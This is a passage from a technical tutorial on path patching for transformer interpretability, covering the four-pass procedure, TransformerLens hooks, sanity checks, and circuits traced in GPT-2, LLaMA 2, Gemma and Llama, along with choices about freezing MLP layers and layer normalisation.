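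| Input of an MLP layer at position $i$ | What that layer writes to $i$ |
| Final residual stream at END | The logits, without help from any later head |

The receiver's position also determines where the sender matters. Only attention heads move information between positions, and pass C freezes all of them except the sender, so what 8.6 writes at "store" can't reach the query of 9.9 at END. An experimenter can therefore replace the sender's output at every position and still measure only what it writes at END. In pass D, the experimenter should overwrite the query only at END. New queries at earlier positions would change what 9.9 writes there, and heads in layers 10 and 11 could carry those changes to END.

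Wang and colleagues chose the copying heads' queries as receivers partly by reasoning about the other two inputs. The heads' value matrices appeared to copy whatever token they were given, so the values needed little explanation. "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so the keys at that position probably contain little about the task. Both arguments are plausible, but patching all three inputs separately is safer. When Wang and colleagues did this one level further back, with the steering heads (8.6 among them) as receivers, heads 3.0 and 0.1 affected the logit difference through both the keys and the values, with opposite signs. Patching keys and values together would have partly cancelled the two effects.

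It makes sense to treat heads that do the same job as one receiver, because a signal they all read may have little effect through any one of them. Merullo and colleagues tried different subsets of the many copying heads in GPT-2 Medium as the receiver and saw no noticeable difference. But they treated head 19.1 separately because it lowers the score of the name it attends to. A mostly different set of earlier heads influenced its queries, which a single run over all the copying heads would not have shown.

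### What the sender's value includes

The replacement output of 8.6 comes from a complete run on the counterfactual prompt, where every component before layer 8 also had its counterfactual value. The replacement therefore includes every upstream difference that reached 8.6. The effect of 0.36 covers everything that reaches the query of 9.9 with 8.6 as the last head on the path, so it does not show that 8.6 computed the information itself.

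Suppose an early head detects the repeated name and passes this information to two steering heads, 7.9 and 8.6. Patching 7.9 into the query of 9.9 removes the early head's information from one route, and patching 8.6 into the same query removes it from the other. The effect measured for each steering head therefore includes some of the early head's contribution. Testing the early head as a sender into the values of 7.9 and 8.6 measures some of that contribution again, so adding up effects from successive levels counts the same information more than once.

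The early head can still influence 9.9 after 8.6 is patched. If 9.9 also reads some of the early head's output directly, that signal keeps its original value throughout.

### Several receivers at once

Pass C computes each receiver's new value with all the other receivers frozen. Suppose the group consists of the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0. The saved query of 10.0 reflects the change in 8.6, but pass C computed it with 9.9's original output. In pass D, 9.9 attends differently and its output changes, but the saved query replaces the query that 10.0 would have computed from that output. If only 9.9's query were patched, its new output could affect 10.0's query. The effect of patching the group can therefore differ from the sum of the separate effects, even if the model responds almost linearly.

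Wang and colleagues noticed the problem among the heads that write to the output, where later heads depend on earlier ones of the same class. To measure what information the steering heads send, they went back to node patching, which preserves these interactions.

Under this rule, if the group includes the final residual stream, the result is only the sender's direct effect on the output, however many heads the group contains. Pass C saves that stream with every head except the sender frozen, and pass D replaces its own final stream with the saved one just before the unembedding, so changes at the other receivers can't reach the logits. The final stream should therefore always be a receiver by itself.

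### Writing the code

*Easy Transformer*, the code for Wang and colleagues' experiments, was a one-time release. For new work, its README recommends TransformerLens, a Python library for reading and editing a model's activations. Version 3 of TransformerLens wraps a model's Hugging Face implementation in a common interface that covers more than 50 architectures.

TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as a named place in the model that normally passes its input on unchanged. The user can attach a function there to read or replace the tensor. `run_with_cache` performs passes A and B, and `run_with_hooks` performs C and D. TransformerLens also has ready-made sweeps for node patching.

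For the example, the hook points can be these (under their older names, which the library's compatibility mode provides):

- `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_z` contains the values that each head has mixed, just before its output matrix. Replacing a head's entry here is equivalent to replacing its output, so this is the place to patch the sender and freeze the rest.
- `blocks.9.attn.hook_q` contains the queries of layer 9. Pass C reads the entry for head 9 at END, and pass D writes to it.

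The library can also expose each head's full output, but according to its source code, this can use up a GPU's memory. Patching at `hook_z` avoids the extra memory use.

If the signal through the MLP layer should not count, a shorter method needs only one patched run. The experimenter subtracts $a^{8.6}(x)$ and adds $a^{8.6}(x')$ where the query of 9.9 reads the stream. This is edge patching, and with several receivers it preserves their influence on one another. The query, key and value inputs normally share one copy of the stream, but edge patching requires a separate copy for each. In TransformerLens, the function `set_use_split_qkv_input` creates these copies. TransformerLens' *joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026), the source file for GPT-2-style attention, makes one copy for the queries per head and one each for the keys and values per key-value head. GPT-2 small therefore needs 36 copies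 per layer. Models with grouped-query attention need fewer.

With this method, it matters whether the copy sits before or after the layer norm, because a head's raw output can only be added before it. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* documents that in compatibility mode the hooks on the split inputs read the stream before normalisation. By default, the copies come after normalisation, according to a comment in the source code. The same module page lists models that normalise after attention, such as OLMo 2, as behaving differently, and notes that the attention layers of DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 do not offer the split inputs.

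NNsight is an alternative for models that TransformerLens does not cover. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes it as an open-source package that can express interventions on any PyTorch model. The paper also presents a shared platform where researchers can run the same code on very large models. A user would build the four passes from NNsight's general operations. For edge patching alone, *How To Do Patching Fast* introduces the AutoCircuit library, which is much faster than the usual hook-based implementations. Learners can start with the study guide *Finding circuits in language models*, which pairs its lesson on the indirect-object task with notebooks 1.4.1 and 1.4.2 of ARENA, a training course for alignment researchers.

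### Prompts and positions

One-token names keep the two prompts aligned. If one name in the counterfactual takes two tokens, the tokens after it shift by one position, and patching puts the sender's output from "gave" at "a" in the original. The experimenter has to check the names as they appear in the prompt, because " John" with a leading space and "John" without one are different tokens.

By default, TransformerLens puts a beginning-of-sequence token in front of the text, even for models trained without one. Someone who numbers positions without counting this token will patch the token before the intended one. Sentences from different templates also have different lengths, so END needs its own index for each prompt in a batch.

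A single pair of prompts is weak evidence, because the model scores "Mary" and "John" differently even in a sentence that mentions neither, and this difference only averages out over many names. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs, and Merullo and colleagues used 1,000 examples. The baseline should come from the same prompts as the patched runs. Dividing the average effect by the average logit difference gives a better percentage than averaging each prompt's percentage, because one prompt with a logit difference near zero can dominate an average of percentages.

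### Sanity checks

The first test is to use the original prompt as its own counterfactual. Every replacement then puts back the value that was already there, so pass D must give the same logit difference as pass B, up to rounding. Both logit differences should come from the same wrapped model. TransformerLens forces a particular attention implementation so that its hooks can read the attention scores, and its output differs from that of the default Hugging Face version by about 0.001 in 32-bit arithmetic.

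If this test fails, a hook left over from an earlier run is a likely cause. Hooks that the user adds outside `run_with_hooks` or the `hooks` context stay in place until the user removes them.

Passing it is weak evidence, because a program that patches nothing also passes. This can easily happen: in the source code of TransformerLens 3, the `hooks` context skips a name that matches no hook point and raises no error, so a typing mistake produces an effect of zero for every head. The test also misses a wrong position or a wrong receiver, since the two prompts are identical everywhere. Other tests have known answers that catch these mistakes:

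- Use a sender in the same layer as the receiver, or in a later one. Patching 9.6 into the query of 9.9 must change nothing, even with a real counterfactual, because both heads read the stream before either writes to it.
- Patch a head in the last layer, such as 11.10, into the final residual stream. No later head exists to freeze, so the result must equal that of node patching. Wang and colleagues found that patching this head raises the logit difference considerably, so a zero here points to a hook that never fired.
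- Compare the stored activations of passes B and D. Everything before layer 9 must be identical, as must the keys and values of 9.9. Its attention weights should differ at END and nowhere else.
- Print the tokens at the patched positions in both prompts.

Even when the code is correct, a large effect needs a baseline, and heads chosen at random from the same layers are a control that is easy to run. Merullo and colleagues used this control in a related experiment on Colored Objects. When they blocked three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. When they blocked three random heads from the same layers instead, accuracy averaged 49.9%.

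## Tracing a circuit backwards from the output: indirect object identification

One run of the four-pass procedure tests one sender against one group of receivers. To explain a whole behaviour, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure in stages, starting from the output. They looked for the heads that directly change the logits, made those heads the next receivers, looked for the heads that change those receivers, and continued towards the first layer. Each stage tests at most 144 senders, so the search doesn't have to cover all 28,512 edges in GPT-2 small. But at each stage the experimenter has to choose which input of the new receivers to patch and work out what the newly found heads do.

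### The heads that write the answer

The model makes its prediction at END, so the first receiver was the final residual stream at that position. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

These effects don't show how a head favours one name over the other. Wang and colleagues suspected that the three helpful heads attend to a name and copy it. They found that the heads' attention from END to "Mary" averaged 0.59. Across 500 sentences, the more attention a head paid to a name, the further its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

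The third check used each head's weights but not its attention pattern. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which it was. All three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. This is better evidence of copying than the correlation because it doesn't depend on the model having already picked out the right name. Wang and colleagues called the three heads name movers.

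Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Their copy score, calculated with the sign of their output reversed, was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the model's prediction, which would reduce the loss when the prediction is wrong.

### What steers the name movers

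The name movers copy whatever name they attend to, so the next step was to find out why they attend to "Mary" more than to "John". Wang and colleagues therefore patched the name movers' queries. The order of the text also supports this choice, because the keys at "Mary" and the first "John" come before "John" is repeated and so can't reflect the repetition, whereas the query at END comes after it.

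Patching the paths from four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) to the name movers' queries substantially lowered the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called these four S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, S.

The four S-inhibition heads attend mainly from END to S2, the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their output gives later heads information about both which name to avoid and where it first occurred. Since the S-inhibition heads hardly attend to S1, the first "John", some earlier head must have brought information about S1's position to S2.

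### Where the model detects the repeated name

At this stage, Wang and colleagues patched the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads separately. No head had a significant effect through the queries, and the values mattered most. This fits the puzzle about S1, because the values determine what a head copies from S2.

Four heads had a significant effect through the values at S2. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the token just after the first "John".

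Attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token is typical of induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues had already described. When a text contains the tokens A B and A then occurs again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises B's score as the next token. To find B, it relies on a head in an earlier layer that has written "the token before this one was A" at B's position. The induction head's query at the second A then matches the key at B.

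If 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, they should depend on previous-token heads through their keys at "went", so Wang and colleagues tested this by making those keys the next receiver. The patching singled out heads 2.2 and 4.11, both of which attend mainly to the previous token. They also tried the induction heads' queries at S2, because researchers had found a second version of the induction mechanism in GPT-2 that works through queries, but they saw no significant effect.

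"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its labels for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads outside the task, on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, which contain no names or grammar. Of all 144 heads, 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest attention to the previous token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attention to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attention to the token after that copy.

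Patching the keys of the S-inhibition heads had revealed three more helpful heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. Their attention is more diffuse, and the random-token test did not identify 0.10 as a duplicate-token head. On ordinary text, 0.10 mostly attends to the current token, but when a name repeats, it attends to the earlier occurrence. Wang and colleagues added all three to the circuit as "fuzzy" members of the two groups.

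The trace ends at these early heads, for which there is less evidence. Wang and colleagues did not have time to check from the weights that the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy their positions. They also did not work out how the induction heads, which usually help to predict the next token, produce a pointer to S1.

The completed circuit looks like this. The last row contains the heads described in the next subsection.

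| Group | Heads | Receiver that revealed them | Main attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final stream at END | END to "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Final stream at END | END to "Mary" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name movers' queries at END | END to S2 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0; fuzzy: 0.10 | S-inhibition values at S2; keys for 0.10 | S2 to S1 |
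| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; fuzzy: 5.8, 5.9 | S-inhibition values at S2; keys for 5.8 and 5.9 | S2 to the token after S1 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads' keys after S1 | Token after S1 to S1 |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final stream at END, without the name movers | END to various names |

If the model finds the answer by avoiding the name that occurs twice, it should do worse when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. Inserting a sentence about John instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

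### What the tracing missed

Each group contains several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked for name movers they had missed. They knocked out the three they had already found, all at once, by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than it should have if these heads were the main source of the answer.

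With the name movers still knocked out, Wang and colleagues repeated the first sweep, from every head to the logits. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. They kept the eight that had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and belonged to no other group. They named these heads backup name movers, although only four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like the originals. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

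Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have reacted to the knockout. They read the residual stream before 9.6 and 9.9 write to it, so their outputs stay exactly the same. If their effect on the logits grew, the cause must be the later MLP layers or the final layer norm, which rescales all remaining signals when the name movers' output is removed.

The negative name movers account for another part of the recovery. After the knockout, they opposed the correct answer less, and 10.7 even began to support it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains this with an edge intervention that replaces the name movers' signal only where the negative heads read it, using values from sentences with three unrelated names. The negative heads then no longer favor "Mary" in their attention, and the gap between their attention to "Mary" and to the first "John" shrinks to 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. They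 normally suppress "Mary" because the name movers have already written it to the stream, so without that signal they have much less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* also reports similar self-repair in early checks on other models, though the details differ. In one retrained version of GPT-2 small, a head opposed the right name less after a knockout, but it had attended equally to both names from the start.

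Wang and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that the model tolerates missing heads because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

The first sweep was not wrong about the name movers. It measured each head's direct effect in an otherwise intact model, where the backup heads contribute little. To make the condition explicit, let $K$ be a set of heads that the experimenter has knocked out, and define

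$$e(h\mid K)=\mathrm{LD}_K-\mathrm{LD}_K[\,h\to\text{logits patched}\,],$$

where $\mathrm{LD}_K$ is the logit difference with those heads missing. The first sweep gives $e(h\mid\varnothing)$ for every head. For 10.7 this is negative, but with $K=\{9.6, 9.9, 10.0\}$ it is positive. An edge therefore has no fixed importance, only an importance for a given state of the rest of the model.

After finding a group of heads, the experimenter should knock out the whole group and repeat the same sweep, because a single remaining name mover may be enough to keep the backups inactive. Anyone who publishes an effect should also report which heads were knocked out when it was measured. Trying every possible $K$ is infeasible because 144 heads have $2^{144}$ subsets, so even a careful search may miss substitutes that appear only after an unusual combination of knockouts.

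Whether the backup heads belong in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. They add little to an explanation of how the intact model produces "Mary". But the circuit needs to include them if it will be used to remove a behaviour by disabling the heads responsible, or to predict what a damaged model will do.

The trace also gives almost no information about MLP layers, because Wang and colleagues looked only for heads. Knocking out the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP layer does little harm, but knocking out all the layers after the first together brings the logit difference to −1.1. The model evidently depends on some of these later layers, and the 26 heads alone don't explain what they contribute.

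### The same circuit on a different task

Merullo and colleagues repeated the trace in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and found the same sequence of head types for the indirect-object task. They then traced the circuit for Colored Objects, a task in which the model names the colour of one of three listed objects, and compared the two circuits stage by stage.

The heads that write the answer were largely the same in both tasks. On Colored Objects, 15.14 and 16.15 contributed 28% and 13% of the logit difference, and both also copy names on the indirect-object task. The early heads that detect repetition also overlapped heavily. The circuits differed mainly in the middle heads, which influence where the copying heads attend. When Merullo and colleagues patched into the copying heads' queries on Colored Objects, they found that the helpful heads were 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15,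 which attend to the object in the question and direct the copying heads towards the right answer, rather than the inhibition heads, which direct them away from a wrong one.

Taking the top 2% of heads at each stage, Merullo and colleagues counted 32 heads across the indirect-object and Colored Objects circuits, of which 25 (78%) belonged to both. The figure depends on that threshold, and they acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. They found much less overlap with the circuit for a task that asks for a year later than a given one. Of its 18 components, only four also appeared in the Colored Objects circuit and three in the indirect-object circuit.

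Merullo and colleagues also used the trace to reduce the model's errors on Colored Objects. They forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover gave 78.1%. The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the gain in accuracy is not very surprising. The behaviour of the copying heads is better evidence for the circuit. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average without any direct adjustment, as one would expect from the edges found on the indirect-object task.

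Counting the heads that two circuits share can miss similarities in what their heads do. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used path patching on CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model, to compare how it recalls objects that a text first describes as being in a box with how it recalls objects that someone puts there later. The two circuits had few early heads in common, but when groups of heads were exchanged between them, the earliest group gave the highest accuracy. Different heads seemed to link an object to its box in each circuit.

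### Arithmetic in LLaMA 2

Some researchers use only the first stage of the trace. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2. Their prompts had the form "42 plus 34 is equal to", and the counterfactual replaced "plus" with "nothing". They patched the path from each attention head and MLP layer to the logits and measured the change in the correct answer's logit.

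Fewer than 5% of the heads mattered. In the 7-billion-parameter model, patching head 12.22 lowered the answer's logit by 14%, and most of the other important heads were in layers 12 to 17. Some of the important heads attend to the numbers and others to the operator. Knocking out the important heads reduced accuracy on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 34.7% to 11.8%. Knocking out random heads changed accuracy on the researchers' own prompts by less than about 2%.

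Zhang and colleagues conclude that the heads collect the numbers and later MLP layers compute the answer. Path patching supports only part of this. Their written algorithm freezes the MLP layers along with the other heads, so the 14% excludes any effect 12.22 has through an MLP layer. The evidence that later MLP layers compute the answer is that the inputs of the middle MLP layers resemble the numbers in the question, while later layers add something closer to the answer. Patching 12.22 into the input of one of those layers would test the link directly.

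The ranking was still useful for training. Fine-tuning only 32 of the smaller model's 1,024 heads raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.6% to 27.4%, while fine-tuning all the parameters raised it to 24.6%. Fine-tuning all the parameters also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 46.0% to 40.5%, while training only the 32 heads left it at about 46%.

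### Tracking swapped objects in Gemma and Llama

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) gives the fullest recent trace, covering four open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. In a typical prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what R contains. A model could update the stored contents of both boxes at the swap, or keep the original contents and select which box to look up when the question is asked.

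Their trace had five stages. The receivers were the logits, then the queries of the heads found in the first stage, the values of the next group, the queries of the group after that and finally the values of the fourth group. At each stage, they kept a fixed number of heads, from 50 at the output to 10 at the earliest stages, and afterwards removed those that contributed less than 1%. They then tested how often the model still ranked the right object first among the candidates when only the circuit's heads were active:

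| Model | Heads kept | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

These accuracies make the circuits look more complete than they are. In Gemma 2 9B, the circuit usually picked the right object, but that object's average lead over the others fell from 8.87 to 2.76 logits.

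Oh and Demberg used the trace to choose specific groups of heads to test. In Gemma 2 9B, the heads that feed the queries of the answer-writing heads seemed to select which box to consult. To check this, the researchers ran a prompt whose answer was in a different place and copied these heads' attention patterns from it into the original run. The logit of the object at that place rose by 6.79. In a control where the objects changed but the place did not, the logit of the new object rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore pass on a location rather than the object, which supports the view that the model applies the swap when it retrieves the answer.

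The choice of receivers may have limited the result for Llama. Oh and Demberg patched into queries and values but not keys, and took the roles of the five groups from an earlier study of a related task. Their later experiments suggested that in the Llama models, the information linking boxes to objects is mainly in the keys, so the circuit could be missing heads that write this information. They also warn that they may have missed backup heads. For Gemma 3 12B, path patching took about 16 hours on one H100 GPU.

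Tan and colleagues use a shorter trace to choose which heads of Qwen3-1.7B keep full attention. They measure each head's direct effect on the output while freezing later attention outputs so that later heads can't compensate. They then patch earlier heads into the important ones, repeating this until no new contributions appear, which takes about two rounds. A head's score is the larger of its direct effect and its effect through other heads, adjusted for consistency across tests. A head with little direct effect can therefore still rank high.

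Only 29 of the model's 448 heads were critical for finding facts in long texts. Tan and colleagues kept full attention in a quarter of the heads, retrained the model, and tested it on texts longer than it was originally built to handle. The model found a single hidden fact 81.7% of the time when they chose the heads by score, 62.6% when they kept the same share in every layer, and 33.0% when they chose at random across the network. Ranking the heads therefore helps, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the benefit comes from tracing the earlier heads.

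## Choosing what to freeze and what to recompute

Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLP layers during path patching, while Zhang and colleagues froze them in their study of arithmetic in LLaMA 2. Both groups wanted to measure a head's direct effect, but they measured different things. The direct effect of one head on another depends on which components the experimenter counts as intermediaries. Experimenters face similar choices about layer normalisation and token positions, and some newer architectures change which choices are available.

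### Whether MLP layers count as intermediaries

Suppose head A is in layer 3 of GPT-2 small and head B is in layer 9. A signal can pass through or skip each of the six MLP layers between them, so $2^6=64$ paths lead from A to B without passing through another head. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, all 64 count as direct. Single-edge patching treats each MLP layer as a node, so only the path that skips all six is direct. Between a head in the first layer and the final residual stream, Wang and colleagues' rule counts 4,096 paths as direct, and single-edge patching counts one.

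*AtP* (2024) defines the effect of a single edge by freezing every node between the two layers. Pass C then doesn't need a separate run, because the experimenter can take values from the two ordinary runs and add the change in the sender's output to the receiver's original input. Changes from several senders also add up at the receiver's input. Neither shortcut works when the MLP layers are recomputed, because they are nonlinear.

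Wang and colleagues' rule suits questions about attention heads alone. It finds a link from A to B even if an MLP layer must convert A's signal into a form B can use. In that case, single-edge patching would measure almost no effect along the direct edge from A to B, and would show the link as two edges, from A to the MLP layer and from the MLP layer to B. A search that freezes the MLP layers but tests only heads would miss the link.

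### The greater-than circuit

The choice of what to freeze matters most when MLP layers do much of the computation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced such a task in GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. They measured performance as the total probability of valid two-digit years minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7%. The counterfactual prompts changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. With these prompts, a component that passes on the start year favours any year after 01, including many that are wrong for the original prompt.

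Hanna et al. (2023) treated both heads and MLP layers as nodes in their study of how GPT-2 small computes greater-than. Patching each component's edge to the logits singled out MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1. They then worked backwards through the MLP layers. For example, to find what feeds MLP 10, they patched each candidate's edge into MLP 10 and let the change reach the logits both directly and through MLP 11. Each of the four MLP layers depended heavily on the ones before it. MLP 9 also depended on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

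The main paths therefore run from the start year to these heads, then through MLP layers 8 to 11 to the logits. The heads attend from the last token to the start year's final two digits and copy them. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of years above that number, while MLP 11 favours roughly the next 50 years.

Hanna and colleagues also measured how much performance fell when they patched an MLP layer's signal only to the logits, or only to the later MLP layers:

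| Sender | Patched to the logits | Patched to later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

For a war that began in 1732, the attention heads' own output favours "32" over every other token, although 32 is not a valid answer. The MLP layers turn this number into a preference for later years. Wang and colleagues' rule could easily mislead here, because patching a path from head 7.10 to the logits would let MLP layers 8 to 11 respond to the altered signal. The effect would probably be large, which might suggest that the head itself writes the answer. Single-edge patching separates the head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through the MLPs.

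Single-edge results can also mislead because they leave out indirect effects. Ranking the MLP layers only by their edges to the logits would put MLP 8 well below MLP 10, although MLP 8 matters a good deal through the layers after it. The ranking correctly shows which layers contribute directly to the answer, but it is a poor guide to which layers the model needs.

Treating a whole MLP layer as one node also does not explain how the layer works inside. Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 and found that most had almost no effect. A neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of scores, so no single neuron can compute greater-than, but the ten most important neurons together approximate it.

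To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the original prompt only to the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, not far below the full model's 81.7%. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6%. On the same task, the automated search of Conmy and colleagues kept 68 edges, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand.

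The circuit also works on some other prompts. On a rising list of years, it recovered 67.8% of the model's performance, and 90.3% after Hanna and colleagues added MLP 7 and two more heads. GPT-2 also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. Given a prompt about a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 predicts a year after 1732.

### Layer normalisation

The difficulty with layer normalisation comes from dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Subtracting the mean is a linear step, so *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating transformers, recomputes the mean and freezes only the divisor. If $r$ is the stream after the mean is subtracted and $\Delta$ is the change that a patch makes to it, then the new standard deviation $\sigma'$ satisfies

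$$\frac{\sigma'^2}{\sigma^2} = 1 + \frac{2\,r\cdot\Delta + |\Delta|^2}{|r|^2}.$$

The term $r\cdot\Delta$ depends on how the change aligns with the output of every other component. If the scale $\sigma$ is recomputed, an edge's effect therefore depends on every other signal that reaches the same receiver. Freezing $\sigma$ at its original value makes each sender's change add a fixed amount to the receiver's input.

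Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out what this does to a logit. If patching a head's edge to the output would change the logit by $\Delta d$ with the scale frozen, the change with a recomputed scale is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta d.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a logit is 15, the frozen-scale effect is −0.5 and $\sigma/\sigma'$ rises by 2%. The rescaling adds 0.3 to the existing logit and turns −0.5 into −0.51, so the total change is −0.21, less than half the frozen-scale effect. The same formula applies to a logit difference, which is usually much smaller than a single logit. For a logit difference of 3.56 with the same frozen-scale effect, the rescaling adds only 0.07 and the total change is −0.44. Measuring a logit difference therefore avoids much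 of the problem at the last layer norm.

The scale usually shifts in the same direction as in this example. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, with its output on unrelated text. $\sigma$ shrank on about 91% of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects, probably because the head's output often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. They estimate that layer normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair, a model's tendency to make up for a missing component.

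In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the two conventions on every head in GPT-2 small. The frozen-scale estimate of a head's direct effect differed from the recomputed one by 49% of the average effect. The difference was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation. But 49% is probably too high for ordinary path patching, because Baroni and colleagues removed each head's output instead of replacing it with a counterfactual one, and measured a single logit.

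Using a model without layer normalisation avoids the choice between freezing and recomputing the normalisation scale. Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 small raised its loss by only about 0.07 compared with a model that had the same amount of fine-tuning. However, the altered models are overconfident, and a circuit found in one may not match the circuit in the original.

Normalisation also accounts for part of the backup behaviour in the indirect-object circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), knocking out the name movers in GPT-2 small increased the measured effect of the backup heads by 0.076 on average. With the normalisation scale frozen, the increase was 0.062, so about a fifth of the original increase came from rescaling. Freezing the scale also made the backups easier to tell from other heads. The chance that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other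 head rose from 94% to 98%.

The case for freezing the scale $\sigma$ is that it isolates what one signal contributes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, argue that recomputing $\sigma$ makes important components look weaker, because removing one shrinks $\sigma$ and so amplifies everything that remains. Without the freeze, their own gradient method ranked input tokens worse for most models and datasets, though some rankings for Qwen-2.5 3B improved. In a toy example from *AtP*, freezing makes a gradient estimate more accurate when the patched vector points in a very different direction from the original, but often less accurate when the two directions are similar.

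Freezing layer normalisation may change little except the size of effects. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) computed the residual stream directions that matter for several tasks, with and without layer normalisation, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Hanna and colleagues found that accounting for normalisation changed only the magnitude of their results for MLP 10's neurons.

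Recomputing the scale is right for predicting what the model would do with the signal replaced, because the rescaling is part of its computation. Freezing is better for dividing a receiver's input among its senders. Patching the stream before normalisation recomputes the scale automatically. To freeze the scale, an experimenter can instead subtract the mean from the sender's change, divide by the original $\sigma$, apply the learned scale, and add the result after normalisation. Both methods are worth trying on edges that are important to the argument. If the ranking changes between the two, part of the apparent effect comes from rescaling.

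### Patching one position or all of them

The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens. If every position gets its own copy of each edge, GPT-2 small's 28,512 edges between heads become about 399,000. Most automated searches avoid this increase by treating each edge the same way at every position.

Patching an edge at several positions at once can hide its importance. Suppose that patching the edge lowers the logit difference by 0.4 at S2 and raises it by 0.3 at END (these figures are also invented). Patching both positions might change it by only 0.1, and a search could discard the edge. A search could also rank an edge with a tiny effect at every position above one with a large effect at a single position.

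In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured two errors that come from summing an edge's scores across token positions. They used gradient estimates of each edge's effect on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. When they ranked edges with and without letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions, the two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. Lists made with the same method on different samples differed by 3.9%. Ranking edges by their score at their strongest position instead of their total score changed the top 1% by 17.5%.

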